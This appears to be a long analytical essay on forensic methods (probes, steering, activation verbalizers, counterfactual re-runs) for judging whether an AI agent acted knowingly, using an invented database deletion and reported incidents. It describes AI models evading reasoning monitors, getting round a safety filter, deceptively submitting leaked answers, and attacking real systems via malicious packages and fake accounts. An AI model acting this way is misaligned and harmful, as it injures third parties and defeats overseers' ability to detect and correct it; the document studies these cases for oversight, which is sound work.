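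OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so the figures don't show that Astra hides things of its own accord. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Monitoring written reasoning may therefore still help detect a long and complicated plot, which a model can hardly carry out without writing down its reasoning. But it might not reveal what the model knew in the case of the deleted database, because recognising a live database from its name takes hardly any reasoning.

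A change in model design could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers more than once before producing a word, so more of the work can happen without leaving any text. The safety experts who objected worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

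If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a fact, that is evidence that the agent didn't know it, and the evidence is stronger the more often an agent that knew would have mentioned it. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent knew the database was live, and she finds no mention of this in its reasoning. If an agent that knew would have mentioned it 80 per cent of the time, her estimate should fall to 17 per cent. If it would have mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, her estimate should fall only to 43 per cent.

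Reasoning text may also be especially scarce before destructive actions. Anthropic studied such actions by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, such as changing a live database in response to a question about it, and found that the model was less likely to take them if it deliberated first. Harmful commands therefore tend to have little reasoning before them. In the terms used for missing records, the reasoning is missing not at random, although the model never wrote it, so no record was lost.

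### Recomputing the activations

If the reasoning text contains no evidence of what the model knew, the activations still may. The harness doesn't log activations, but an investigator can rebuild them by running the saved weights over the complete text, the same way the cache is rebuilt after a restart, and record them at every layer and token. Random sampling doesn't affect this, because the text already contains the words the model chose. The small rounding differences that Lorup measured shouldn't change a probe's result unless it was close to the threshold.

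Recomputing a model's activations requires the exact text the model was given. If nobody can recover what the agent read between 2.10 and 2.50, investigators can't recompute its activations at 2.30. If they fill the gap with a guess, they will get activations for the guessed text, which may differ from the ones the model had.

Recomputing activations from too much text is just as misleading. A compaction might have removed the rule about customer data from the agent's context before the deletion. If the engineer then recomputed the activations from the full log, she might well find a strong representation of the rule, but it would come from text the agent no longer had and would not be evidence that the agent knew the rule when it acted.

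The recomputation should include any false text the agent read. If a tool wrongly reported that `live_14` was a test copy, replacing that report with the truth would give the wrong activations. For most commercial models, the provider holds the weights, so the company would have to send the provider its copy of the text and trust it to investigate its own model.

### Reading a state with a probe

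A linear probe treats a property as a direction among the activations and measures how far a given token lies along it. To build one for "this database is live", an investigator collects texts about databases of both kinds, runs the model over them and averages the activations for each kind. One recipe then gives

$$v_k\propto\frac{\bar h_k^{\text{live}}-\bar h_k^{\text{test}}}{\sigma_k^2},\qquad s=\sum_k h_k v_k$$

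where $h_k$ is the *k*th of several thousand numbers at one layer, the bars mark averages, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of that number within each kind of text, and *s* is the score. Dividing by the variance gives less weight to numbers that jump about for other reasons. Suppose there were only two numbers, with equal variances. If they averaged 3 and 5 for live databases and 1 and 5 for test databases, only the first would distinguish them, and the probe would ignore the second. A token with 2.8 as its first number would look live.

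Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used this recipe to measure four mood-like states, such as happiness and focus, in eight open models. They trained each probe on a model's answers to 20 to 24 neutral questions, each answered under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad. They chose the layer where the probe best separated 40 texts held out of training. To validate the probes further, they pushed the activations along each probe's direction. This changed the tone of the model's answers, and with a median accuracy of 82 per cent, another model could tell which way they had pushed. As a second check, they removed the instructions from the text and found that answers written under an instruction to be happy or focused, for example, still scored higher than answers written under the opposite instruction.

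The study's main result is that asking a model a question can shift its measured state. The researchers measured a state, asked the model to rate it from 0 to 9, and measured it again at the start of the answer. Compared with an ordinary next message, the question shifted the measured score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it just as much. The ratings were also much more closely related to the state after the question than to the state before it. The study covered moods in models of at most 27 billion parameters, which are very different from a belief about a database, but the engineer should still take her reading at the delete command, before any text that asks about it.

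A probe for belief is harder to train than a probe for mood. If the investigator labels her training texts by whether each database really was live, the probe may learn to detect signs of a live database in the text, perhaps only the name `live_14`, whether or not the model has taken them in. She therefore needs cases in which the model is wrong, such as live databases with misleading labels that it treats as test copies, and test databases that it treats as live. If the probe's scores in these cases match what the databases really are rather than how the model treats them, the probe isn't measuring the model's belief. She also needs cases in which the engineer in the text believes one thing and the model has been told another, because a model can represent both beliefs.

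Even a good probe score shows only that the information could be read from the model's activations. The probe that beat chance on an untrained network illustrates this, because such a network can't have been using the information. Herrmann and Levinstein's last condition for belief, that the model uses the state to guide what it does, needs a separate test.

Conversely, a model can use information that it can't put into words. In the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, models learned to choose products for fictitious characters, but only some could describe the preferences they were following. In the models that described them accurately, the trained components that mattered most for choosing and for describing were both at layer 38. In the others, the components that mattered most for describing were still at layer 38, but those for choosing were at layer 49. The preferences may have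 been stored too late in the network for the parts that produce descriptions to use them. Such a model would act on what it had learned, write nothing about it, and describe it wrongly when asked.

### Changing the state to see what depends on it

Steering tests whether a model uses a state by changing it. As Lindsey did when he planted concepts, the investigator adds a multiple of the direction to the activations,

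$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

and lets the model carry on. A positive *α* strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. If the model's conduct changes, the direction has some influence on it.

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction will disturb it, so the comparison has to include steering of the same strength in random directions. Martorell and Bianchi found that steering moved the models' ratings the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But when they tested 20 random directions in two of the models, only four of the eight steering effects were larger than all the random effects. The states also overlapped. A model's rating was most closely related to the probe for the state the model was asked to rate in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

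Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which an early version of the model searched a running program's memory for credentials that it needed but didn't have. Researchers steered the model using a "feature" for "unsafe and risky code", a direction in its activations that they had found with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Such a network learns to describe activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large stock, and researchers name each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Surprisingly, weakening and strengthening the feature both made the model less likely to search the memory. With the feature weakened, the idea no longer came up and the model went about the task in ordinary ways, whereas with it strengthened, the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

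Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden act and something bad about it. Weak activation makes the model more likely to consider the act, while strong activation makes it less likely to carry it out. An investigator who tested only one strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. If she strengthened the "forbidden" feature and the agent stopped deleting databases, she would know that a strong enough activation would have prevented the deletion, but not whether the weaker activation at the time played any part in it.

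A detail of the command may also be better evidence than the deletion itself. An agent that knew the database was live and didn't care would still delete it when "live" was weakened. But suppose the host refuses to delete a live database unless the command includes `--force`, and the agent included it on the first attempt. If weakening "live" makes `--force` disappear, and weakening random directions doesn't, then the agent was using the fact that the database was live when it wrote the command.

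### Turning activations into words

Probes and steering can only test properties that the investigator has already thought of, but other tools are more open-ended. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos Preview, which it calls an activation verbalizer, to describe in ordinary language what the activations for a single token represent. Because the verbalizer is itself a language model, it can confabulate, and Anthropic warns that it may invent details of the text. Its researchers put more trust in concepts that recur, especially across several tokens.

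This is a reasonable rule, but repetition doesn't rule out a shared error. If every token comes from a session about deleting databases, the verbalizer might produce "risk of data loss" each time because people usually mention that risk when they discuss the topic. The engineer can check by running the verbalizer on tokens about the thirteen databases that the agent was supposed to delete. If the risk of losing customer data comes up just as often there, its appearance for the fourteenth isn't evidence that the agent saw a particular risk in deleting that one.

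*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the representations that a model is poised to put into words at a given moment. These representations, which the paper calls the J-space, are closer to what people mean by having a fact in mind. A model can report what is in the J-space, hold something there on request, and use it for reasoning steps that it never writes down. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can go on to the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still talked normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

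Finding "customer data" in the J-space just before the delete command would be better evidence of knowledge than a probe score, because the model could have used that concept for many purposes, including deciding not to delete. It wouldn't be conclusive, since a model considering whether a database holds customer data is also poised to say those words. Not finding it would be much weaker evidence that the model didn't know. Models do most things without the J-space, including recalling simple facts, and an agent that has already deleted many databases might not need it to delete another.

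### What Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview contains the most detailed published attempts to find out whether a model knew it was doing wrong. The cases involve early versions of the model, and Anthropic selected them as notable, so they don't show how often a model knows it is doing wrong. They are useful mainly because the answers differ from case to case.

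One closely resembles the case of the deleted database. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer had appeared, features related to cheating and to having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that it would look, in the words of its reasoning, "tight but not implausibly tight". The episode therefore began as a mistake and became a knowing deception at an identifiable step.

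The evidence for the deception is stronger than the evidence for the accident. The model wrote down its plan to avoid suspicion, and the features and the verbalizer's output were consistent with it. The evidence for the accident is that nothing showed up, but the autoencoder may lack the relevant feature, or nobody may have looked at it. An accident is also the more natural reading, since the search was written to fix something else.

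The findings on the credential search were less definite. After the user told the model, "But you did it before!", it tried one source of credentials after another. Features for security risks grew stronger as the search continued, and the verbalizer's output for one step included the words "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concluded that the model may have been aware that its actions were unsafe or crossed a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. In the Model Penal Code's terms, that looks more like recklessness than knowledge.

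In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a script that would switch off permission checks. The model agreed that the filter was right, then wrote a version that left the user to add the forbidden setting. Features for policy violations, evasion and secrecy were active as it did so, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic thinks the features reflected that the model was getting round a check, not that it judged this to be wrong. Someone who had looked only at the feature labels would probably have concluded that the model knew it was doing wrong.

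A feature related to wrongdoing can be active even when there is no rule to break. A bug in one training task left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them. The model seems to have taken the missing tool for a prohibition. If so, it believed it was breaking a rule when it wasn't, and its internal state would not help in deciding whether it had broken one.

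Searching through many features creates a further risk of false alarms. Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99 per cent of a comparison set. That threshold is sensible for one feature, but an investigator who checks 100 unrelated features against it has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one above it in a normal transcript. Anthropic therefore removed groups of transcripts in which a feature was active for an ordinary reason, such as the model reading about deception, and had people review the most worrying of the rest. Someone investigating a single incident should write down which features she will check before she starts.

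Different tools can also give conflicting results about the same internal state. Anthropic tried to measure how often Mythos Preview took a situation for a test, because an agent might delete a live database if it believes the data isn't real. In simulated conversations designed to test its conduct, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed some sign of this belief, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In most of the 7.6 per cent, the model didn't write that it suspected a test. In about 2,700 turns from coding sessions inside the company, the verbalizer found signs of the belief in only seven, and the model didn't mention the belief in writing in any of them. But a probe for the same belief was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic was more confident when both tools flagged the same transcript.

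### Did it know the database was live?

Even if the provider agrees to help and the 2.51 request contains everything the agent had read at 2.30, no single reading of the internal activations would establish that the agent knew the database was live, though some would be stronger evidence than others.

| Finding | Why it supports knowledge | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning text at 2.29 identifies the customer database | The agent wrote it before the act and could read it at 2.30 | The agent dismissed the idea in the next sentence |
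| The "live" probe scores high at the delete command | The model had the information | The probe responds to the name, or to what somebody else believed |
| Weakening "live" removes `--force` from the command | The model used the information in writing the command | The steering disturbed the model in general |
| The verbalizer mentions customer data for several tokens before the command | The concept was present without a prompt from the investigator | The verbalizer mentions it for every database |

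If random directions had no such effect, the third finding would be the strongest because it connects the model's internal state to its action. The other findings would add less than they seem to, because the probe and the verbalizer both use the same activations, which the model computed from the same text. A misleading word in that text could affect both of them and the agent's reasoning.

The engineer should take readings at every step from 2.05 onwards, because when "live" appears matters as much as whether it appears. If the score rises at 2.25, when the agent first sees a customer's name, and stays high until the command, that would support the view that the agent knew. If it rises only when the host replies that it has deleted 40,000 customer records, that would suggest the agent found out too late, as long as the probe had worked on similar databases before any such reply.

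A claim that the agent didn't know the database was live also needs evidence. A low score on the "live" probe isn't enough, because the probe may be poor. The case would be stronger if the agent called the database an idle copy in its reasoning, a separate probe for "test copy" scored high when the agent issued the command, and strengthening the "live" representation made the agent stop and ask. Together, these findings would suggest that the agent acted on a false belief.

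None of this would establish that the agent knew the deletion was forbidden. Testing that would require a separate probe, trained on acts that the model had and hadn't been told it could carry out. An agent that had misread its instructions could score high for "live" and low for "forbidden", in which case it would have known which database it was deleting but still have deleted it by mistake.

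## Re-running the episode to test what the system believed

Probes and steering require access to a model's internal numbers, which most companies don't have. Another experiment requires only the ability to run the model. The investigator gives the model the same text with one fact changed and checks whether it still does the harmful thing. If the agent in the invented case usually leaves `live_14` alone when its context says plainly that this is the customer database, it probably wasn't acting on that fact at 2.30.

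The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls this sort of follow-up "model forensics". It points out that a bad action isn't enough to show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had benign reasons. The right fix also depends on the reason, since a simple text filter won't stop a model that is deliberately subverting its developers.

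### How to re-run an episode

The engineer starts from the last full request that the harness sent before the delete command. She needs the exact version of the model, its settings (such as how randomly it chooses words), the tool list and every word of the text. She lets the model continue from that point perhaps a hundred times and records how often it issues the delete command. That rate is her baseline. She then changes one fact in the text, runs another hundred and compares the two rates.

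The results vary mainly because the software picks words at random, though rounding differences of the kind Lorup measured add a little variation. If the agent deletes the database in only 3 of 100 unchanged baseline re-runs, either the original deletion was an unlikely chance outcome or the engineer failed to restore something that mattered.

The starting point also affects what she is testing. If she starts just after the agent wrote "deleting it frees the most space", the decision is already in the text, and she will learn little about how the agent reached it. If she starts at 2.05, the agent has time to form a different plan, but it may never reach `live_14`.

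Besides supplying a fact, the added sentence "This database holds live customer data" may suggest to the model that somebody is worried about the data. For comparison, she should do another hundred runs with an equally prominent sentence about something irrelevant, such as the age of the disk.

Outside systems are the hardest part to restore. The customer database has changed since the afternoon of the deletion, and nobody would want an agent to delete it again for an experiment. If the engineer stops each re-run at the delete command, before the harness carries it out, she doesn't need the database. For longer re-runs, she has to supply the tools' replies. She can use the recorded replies until the agent sends a command it didn't send the first time. After that, she needs a working copy of the system or another model to make up the replies, and every invented reply makes the re-run less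 like the original episode.

### From a rate to a single run

Suppose the agent deletes the customer database in 80 of 100 unchanged re-runs. The engineer then adds a line to the database listing to state that `live_14` holds live customer data. With that line added, the agent might still delete the database in 75 of 100 re-runs, or in only 10.

For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from *n* re-runs, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

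$$(p_1-p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The fall from 80 to 75 could easily be chance, because the interval runs from a rise of about 7 points to a fall of about 17. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take over 500 re-runs of each kind. The fall from 80 to 10 has an interval of about 60 to 80 points.

A fall to 10 suggests the agent usually deletes the database because it doesn't realise the database is live, which points towards a mistake. If the figure stays at 75, that mistake probably wasn't the main cause. The agent may have already recognised the database as live, thought it had permission to delete it, or not believed the new line. The engineer can test whether the agent thought it had permission by adding a different line, such as "Do not delete customer data", and she can read the reasoning in the re-runs to see whether the agent believed the listing.

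The rates also put limits on what would have happened in a single run. Suppose the same 100 sets of random numbers were used with and without the new line. If the agent deletes the database in 80 runs without the line and 10 with it, at most 10 of those 80 would still have ended in deletion, so the line would have prevented at least 70, or 87.5 per cent. If the agent instead deletes the database in 75 runs with the line, the line would have prevented between 5 and 25 of the 80 deletions, or 6 to 31 per cent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the share of deletions the line would have prevented the probability of necessity. The limits ignore sampling error, and they apply to the actual run only if it was a typical harmful one.

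Even so, the re-runs test what the agent would have done after reading a line that it never read in the original run. The explicit line might have stopped an agent that mistook the live database for a test copy, but it might also have stopped one that noticed the database was live and talked itself into deleting it. Re-runs measure a tendency under given conditions, and an investigator has to infer from that tendency what the agent believed in one past run.

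### Anthropic's first diagnosis

Anthropic's changing account of its own incidents shows how much re-runs can add. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had also said that the model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by a partner called Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

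Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one real company's application. It stopped when it concluded the company was real.

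Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated. The evidence for this belief was mostly their reasoning text. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates, and partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

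A month later, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two failures in the models themselves. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, here meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It was still unclear whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

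Anthropic also asked its testing partners to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet". This is a sensible change because the old wording was a factual claim that turned out to be false here, and a model that finds itself online has to work out how to interpret that claim. The new wording is an instruction, so it still applies if the model has access.

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the original search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and seven later attempts to abandon the task also failed. Between these attempts, it broke into another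 organisation's machine and read someone's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models had believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now called the motivated reasoning "biased reasoning" and treated it, along with recklessness, as a form of misalignment. Much of the new evidence came from re-runs of the three incidents it had reported in July.

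### What Anthropic varied

Anthropic edited the transcripts, let the models continue from them, and used a language model to classify what the models did. When a re-run lasted more than one turn, a Claude model made up the tools' replies.

| Model | Change to the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to adopt the PyPI plan | None | Acted outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs |
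| | Signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details | Still about 45% |
| | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route; looked for a simulated route in 22% |
| Research model, where it had originally stopped | None | Stopped within ten turns in 5.5% |
| | Company details made to look fictional | Never stopped |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Always stopped |
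| Opus 4.7, facing the real company's website | None | Read from or attacked the site in about 69% |
| | A registration record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| | A banner saying that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it reading |
| | A firmer prohibition in the user's message | 0% |

When signs that the target was real were added, the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model acted outside the test environment as often as before. This resembles the hypothetical fall from 80 to 75, and it suggests that the model's stated belief in a simulation had little influence on what it did.

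The blunt line about the public internet complicates this, because adding it stopped every upload by the original route. If Mythos 5 had already been certain that it was dealing with the real PyPI, the line should have made little difference. Together, the results fit a model that goes ahead as long as there is some room for doubt, which in the Model Penal Code's terms is closer to recklessness than to knowledge.

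But the line may have worked partly because it was the last thing the model read. Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came right before its next turn, and 55, 45 or 40 per cent of the time when one, two or three turns came in between. It never stopped without the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity influences it more than what it read earlier. Mythos 5 could therefore have recognised that it was on the real internet at one point in the incident and still carried on a few turns later. Putting the blunt line several turns earlier would help to test this.

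The 45 per cent is a rough figure. When Anthropic compared several models at the same point in the transcript, Mythos 5 went ahead on the next turn about 77 per cent of the time. The two tests differed in length and in what they measured. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the rate from any one classifier.

### Evidence of biased reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. The company showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions.

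The two figures are far apart, but they measure different things. Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question, while the original model ignored the issue in 27 per cent of its actions. The original had also been told that it had no internet access. A model with good reason to think it is in a simulation would be right to discount realistic details, and Anthropic had pointed out in July that tests of this kind often include them. But the signs accumulated over nearly 1,900 actions and Mythos 5 never ran a systematic check, which makes bias more likely. It even tried to obtain cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which would be an odd requirement for an exercise.

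Next, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model adopted the PyPI plan, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent. It was close to zero after a compaction around action 870, and remained close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. After another compaction it jumped to about 40 per cent.

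Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. The later answers fit several explanations. By action 1,400 the model may have come to believe its own claim that the environment was simulated, perhaps because the summary had presented this as settled. Or it may still have had doubts but been less willing to admit them. The model was twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described the question as a private note (27 against 13 per cent), which gives the second explanation some support. Tools that put activations into words also found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. Anthropic regards that evidence as weak.

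So the answer to whether Mythos 5 knew may differ between the decision at action 70 and the upload at action 1,400, even though both were part of the same attack.

### The research model and Opus 4.7

In July the research model had been the reassuring case, because it recognised a real company and stopped without anyone telling it to. The re-runs make that look like luck. From the same point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. If each further stretch of ten turns carried the same independent chance, the probability of having stopped after *k* stretches would be

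$$1-(1-0.055)^k$$

which passes one half after about 130 turns. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, most runs might never stop.

The evidence still affected what this model did. It never stopped when the company looked fictional, and always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. That makes a mistaken belief a much more plausible cause of the attack than it is for Mythos 5. But the belief also seems to have been convenient. When Anthropic re-ran the stretch where the model tested whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded in 75 per cent of re-runs that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replaced the mixed evidence with unambiguous signs of reality, the model left the real systems alone and looked for other targets that might be simulated.

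Part of the problem was that the model had no acceptable way to stop. Anthropic added an instruction that let it end an impossible task without penalty. In re-runs that started from the loss of its target, the model then gave up within four turns every time. A model that attacks strangers because nobody has told it that it may stop needs a different remedy from one that would rather attack them than fail.

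Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of the three. It described the company's website as real in its reasoning, so a registration record proving this should not have changed its behavior, and the record made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut its activity by two-thirds. Opus 4.7 apparently knew that the website was real and wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack the site. The published percentages would fit 48 re-runs per condition. With that many, the two-point fall after the registration record has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate effect, but the banner's effect is far too large to be chance.

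When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no authorisation. This doesn't prove that the model had known all along, because the follow-up question was leading and models readily change their answers under pressure. The banner is better evidence because it changed what the model did.

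Anthropic hasn't re-run the fourth incident, so there is no comparison to show whether a warning would have stopped the early Opus 4.6. The records suggest that the model gave little thought to whether it was attacking strangers, since only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages mention the possibility.

### How much the conditions matter

Mythos 5 behaved harmfully in 82 per cent of 150 runs of a new, simulated exercise, which was not a re-run of the PyPI incident. The exercise had no permitted solution, and another AI system built the environment and actively tried to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as harmful if the model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package.

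The same model behaved quite differently in other tests. It tried to escape its restricted environment in 59 per cent of runs on coding tasks that it couldn't complete otherwise, but it never attacked in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports on a later test, Siren, which placed useful but forbidden resources within reach during routine tasks. Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, and stating the rules explicitly reduced models' attempts to go beyond their limits. None of these figures is Mythos 5's overall rate of misbehaviour or the probability that it acted knowingly on a particular day.

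Simulated tests are harder to use for judging whether a model believed it was in a simulation, because in the test that belief is true. In every harmful run of the 82 per cent exercise, Mythos 5 had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Similarly, in a re-run with invented tool replies, the model may notice that the replies look artificial and behave as it would in an exercise. This would make a false belief during the original incident look more natural than it was.

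The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In one attack, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that AISI also tried stating explicitly that a real person was on the other side, and that the rate of attacks didn't fall.

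That is very close to the hypothetical 75. The blunt line in Anthropic's re-runs did stop Mythos 5, but the two tests used different statements, and a model can accept that a developer is real while still believing that the developer has agreed to take part. The settings also differed, since AISI had intended the model to have internet access. Given both results, an investigator should be wary of relying on one wording of one fact.

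Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. A model that suspects a test may therefore behave well because it expects to be watched, or recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

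### METR's proposal and access to the models

In *methodology for inferring propensities of llms*, a propensity is what a model will try to do, as opposed to what it can do. METR proposed in July 2026 that AI companies should log incidents systematically and investigate the propensities behind the worst ones. According to The Decoder, the questions METR wants answered include how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident, whether it tried to deceive anyone, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't answer the last question from a log, because it concerns things the agent didn't do.

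METR also wants investigators to look for causes in training, for example by searching the training data for similar behaviour or retraining a model without part of the data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR accepts that narrower findings may have to come first. Anthropic's July account shows the risk of relying on early findings, because its description of what the models believed held up for only about a month, although its description of what they did has mostly held up.

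Anthropic's September assessment covers much of METR's list, including training. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found less bias in a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in respecting boundaries, including impossible tasks where the right response was to give up. This helps explain why the model was prone to such errors, but it doesn't settle what the model believed at action 1,400.

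So far these figures come from Anthropic's own work, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. It has also signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR's other recent work on Anthropic doesn't independently check the figures. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's risk report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that a METR report of 5 November on AI research at Anthropic is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

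In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues couldn't re-run the episode because they had no access to OpenAI's encrypted research model. Their work also excluded earlier incidents from training, according to the summary reposted by beSpacific (2026). With access to the model, an investigator could have tested how much the agents' false belief about the scorer mattered. The investigator could have restarted the agents from a point before the attack, added a line saying that the scorer checked only the flag, and counted how many still targeted Hugging Face.

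## Reaching a finding on incomplete evidence

The engineer in the invented case may have a confession, a log with a gap, a few lines of reasoning text and some re-runs. Her company wants to know whether the agent made a mistake or acted knowingly. She shouldn't answer that in one step, because the records may settle only part of the question.

### Four findings to keep apart

| Finding | Evidence that suffices | Gap that defeats it |
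|---|---|---|
| The agent did the act | Records from two separate writers that agree, such as the host's log and the harness's saved request | Another program uses the same account, and only the agent's word connects it to the command |
| The act breached a named standard | The exact wording of the instruction, and every later message that could have changed it | The prompt is missing, or a colleague may have given permission in a message nobody kept |
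| The agent represented the relevant fact | The text the model had before the command, plus reasoning text written before the act or a test showing that the fact guided the act | Nobody can recover that text, or a compaction summary is missing |
| The cause is undetermined | A list of the explanations still standing, and a record of searches for anything that would separate them | A log, backup or outside company that nobody has checked |

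The engineer decides whether the model broke a rule by checking the instruction the company gave, but she decides whether it did so knowingly by checking the text the model had. A deletion can therefore break a rule that the harness had already dropped from the model's context.

To find that the agent knowingly broke a rule, the engineer has to prove the act, the breach and the agent's knowledge of both the rule and the database. Calling the breach a mistake also requires some evidence of what the agent was trying to do, such as a line in which the agent calls `live_14` an idle copy, even though "mistake" sounds milder and safer. If she can prove only the act and the breach, she should report a breach and say that she doesn't know what the agent knew.

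A finding of "undetermined" can also be wrong. Tesla said it didn't have key data from the Key Largo crash, but the data turned up on the car's computer.

### Weighing a confession against a line of reasoning

To combine evidence about what the agent knew, the engineer can ask how much more likely each item would be if the agent knew than if it didn't. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. If *K* means that the agent knew its instructions forbade deleting this database, and *E* is an item of evidence, then

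$$\frac{P(K\mid E)}{P(\text{not }K\mid E)}=\frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not }K)}\times\frac{P(E\mid K)}{P(E\mid \text{not }K)}$$

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. The engineer starts with a 50 per cent chance that the agent knew. She thinks a restarted agent would confess with probability 0.9 if the earlier run had known and 0.8 if it hadn't, because agents confess to nearly anything when someone is upset. A confession is therefore 1.125 times as likely if the earlier run knew as if it didn't, which raises her estimate to about 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

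Suppose she finds reasoning text, written before the act, that mentions the prohibition. An agent that knew would write such a line with probability 0.6, and one that didn't know would write it with probability 0.05, perhaps because it thought the rule applied to another database and mistook `live_14` for a test copy. The ratio is 12, so her estimate rises from even odds to about 92 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.65). Adding the confession raises it only to 93 per cent, even if the confession and the reasoning text are independent given what the agent knew.

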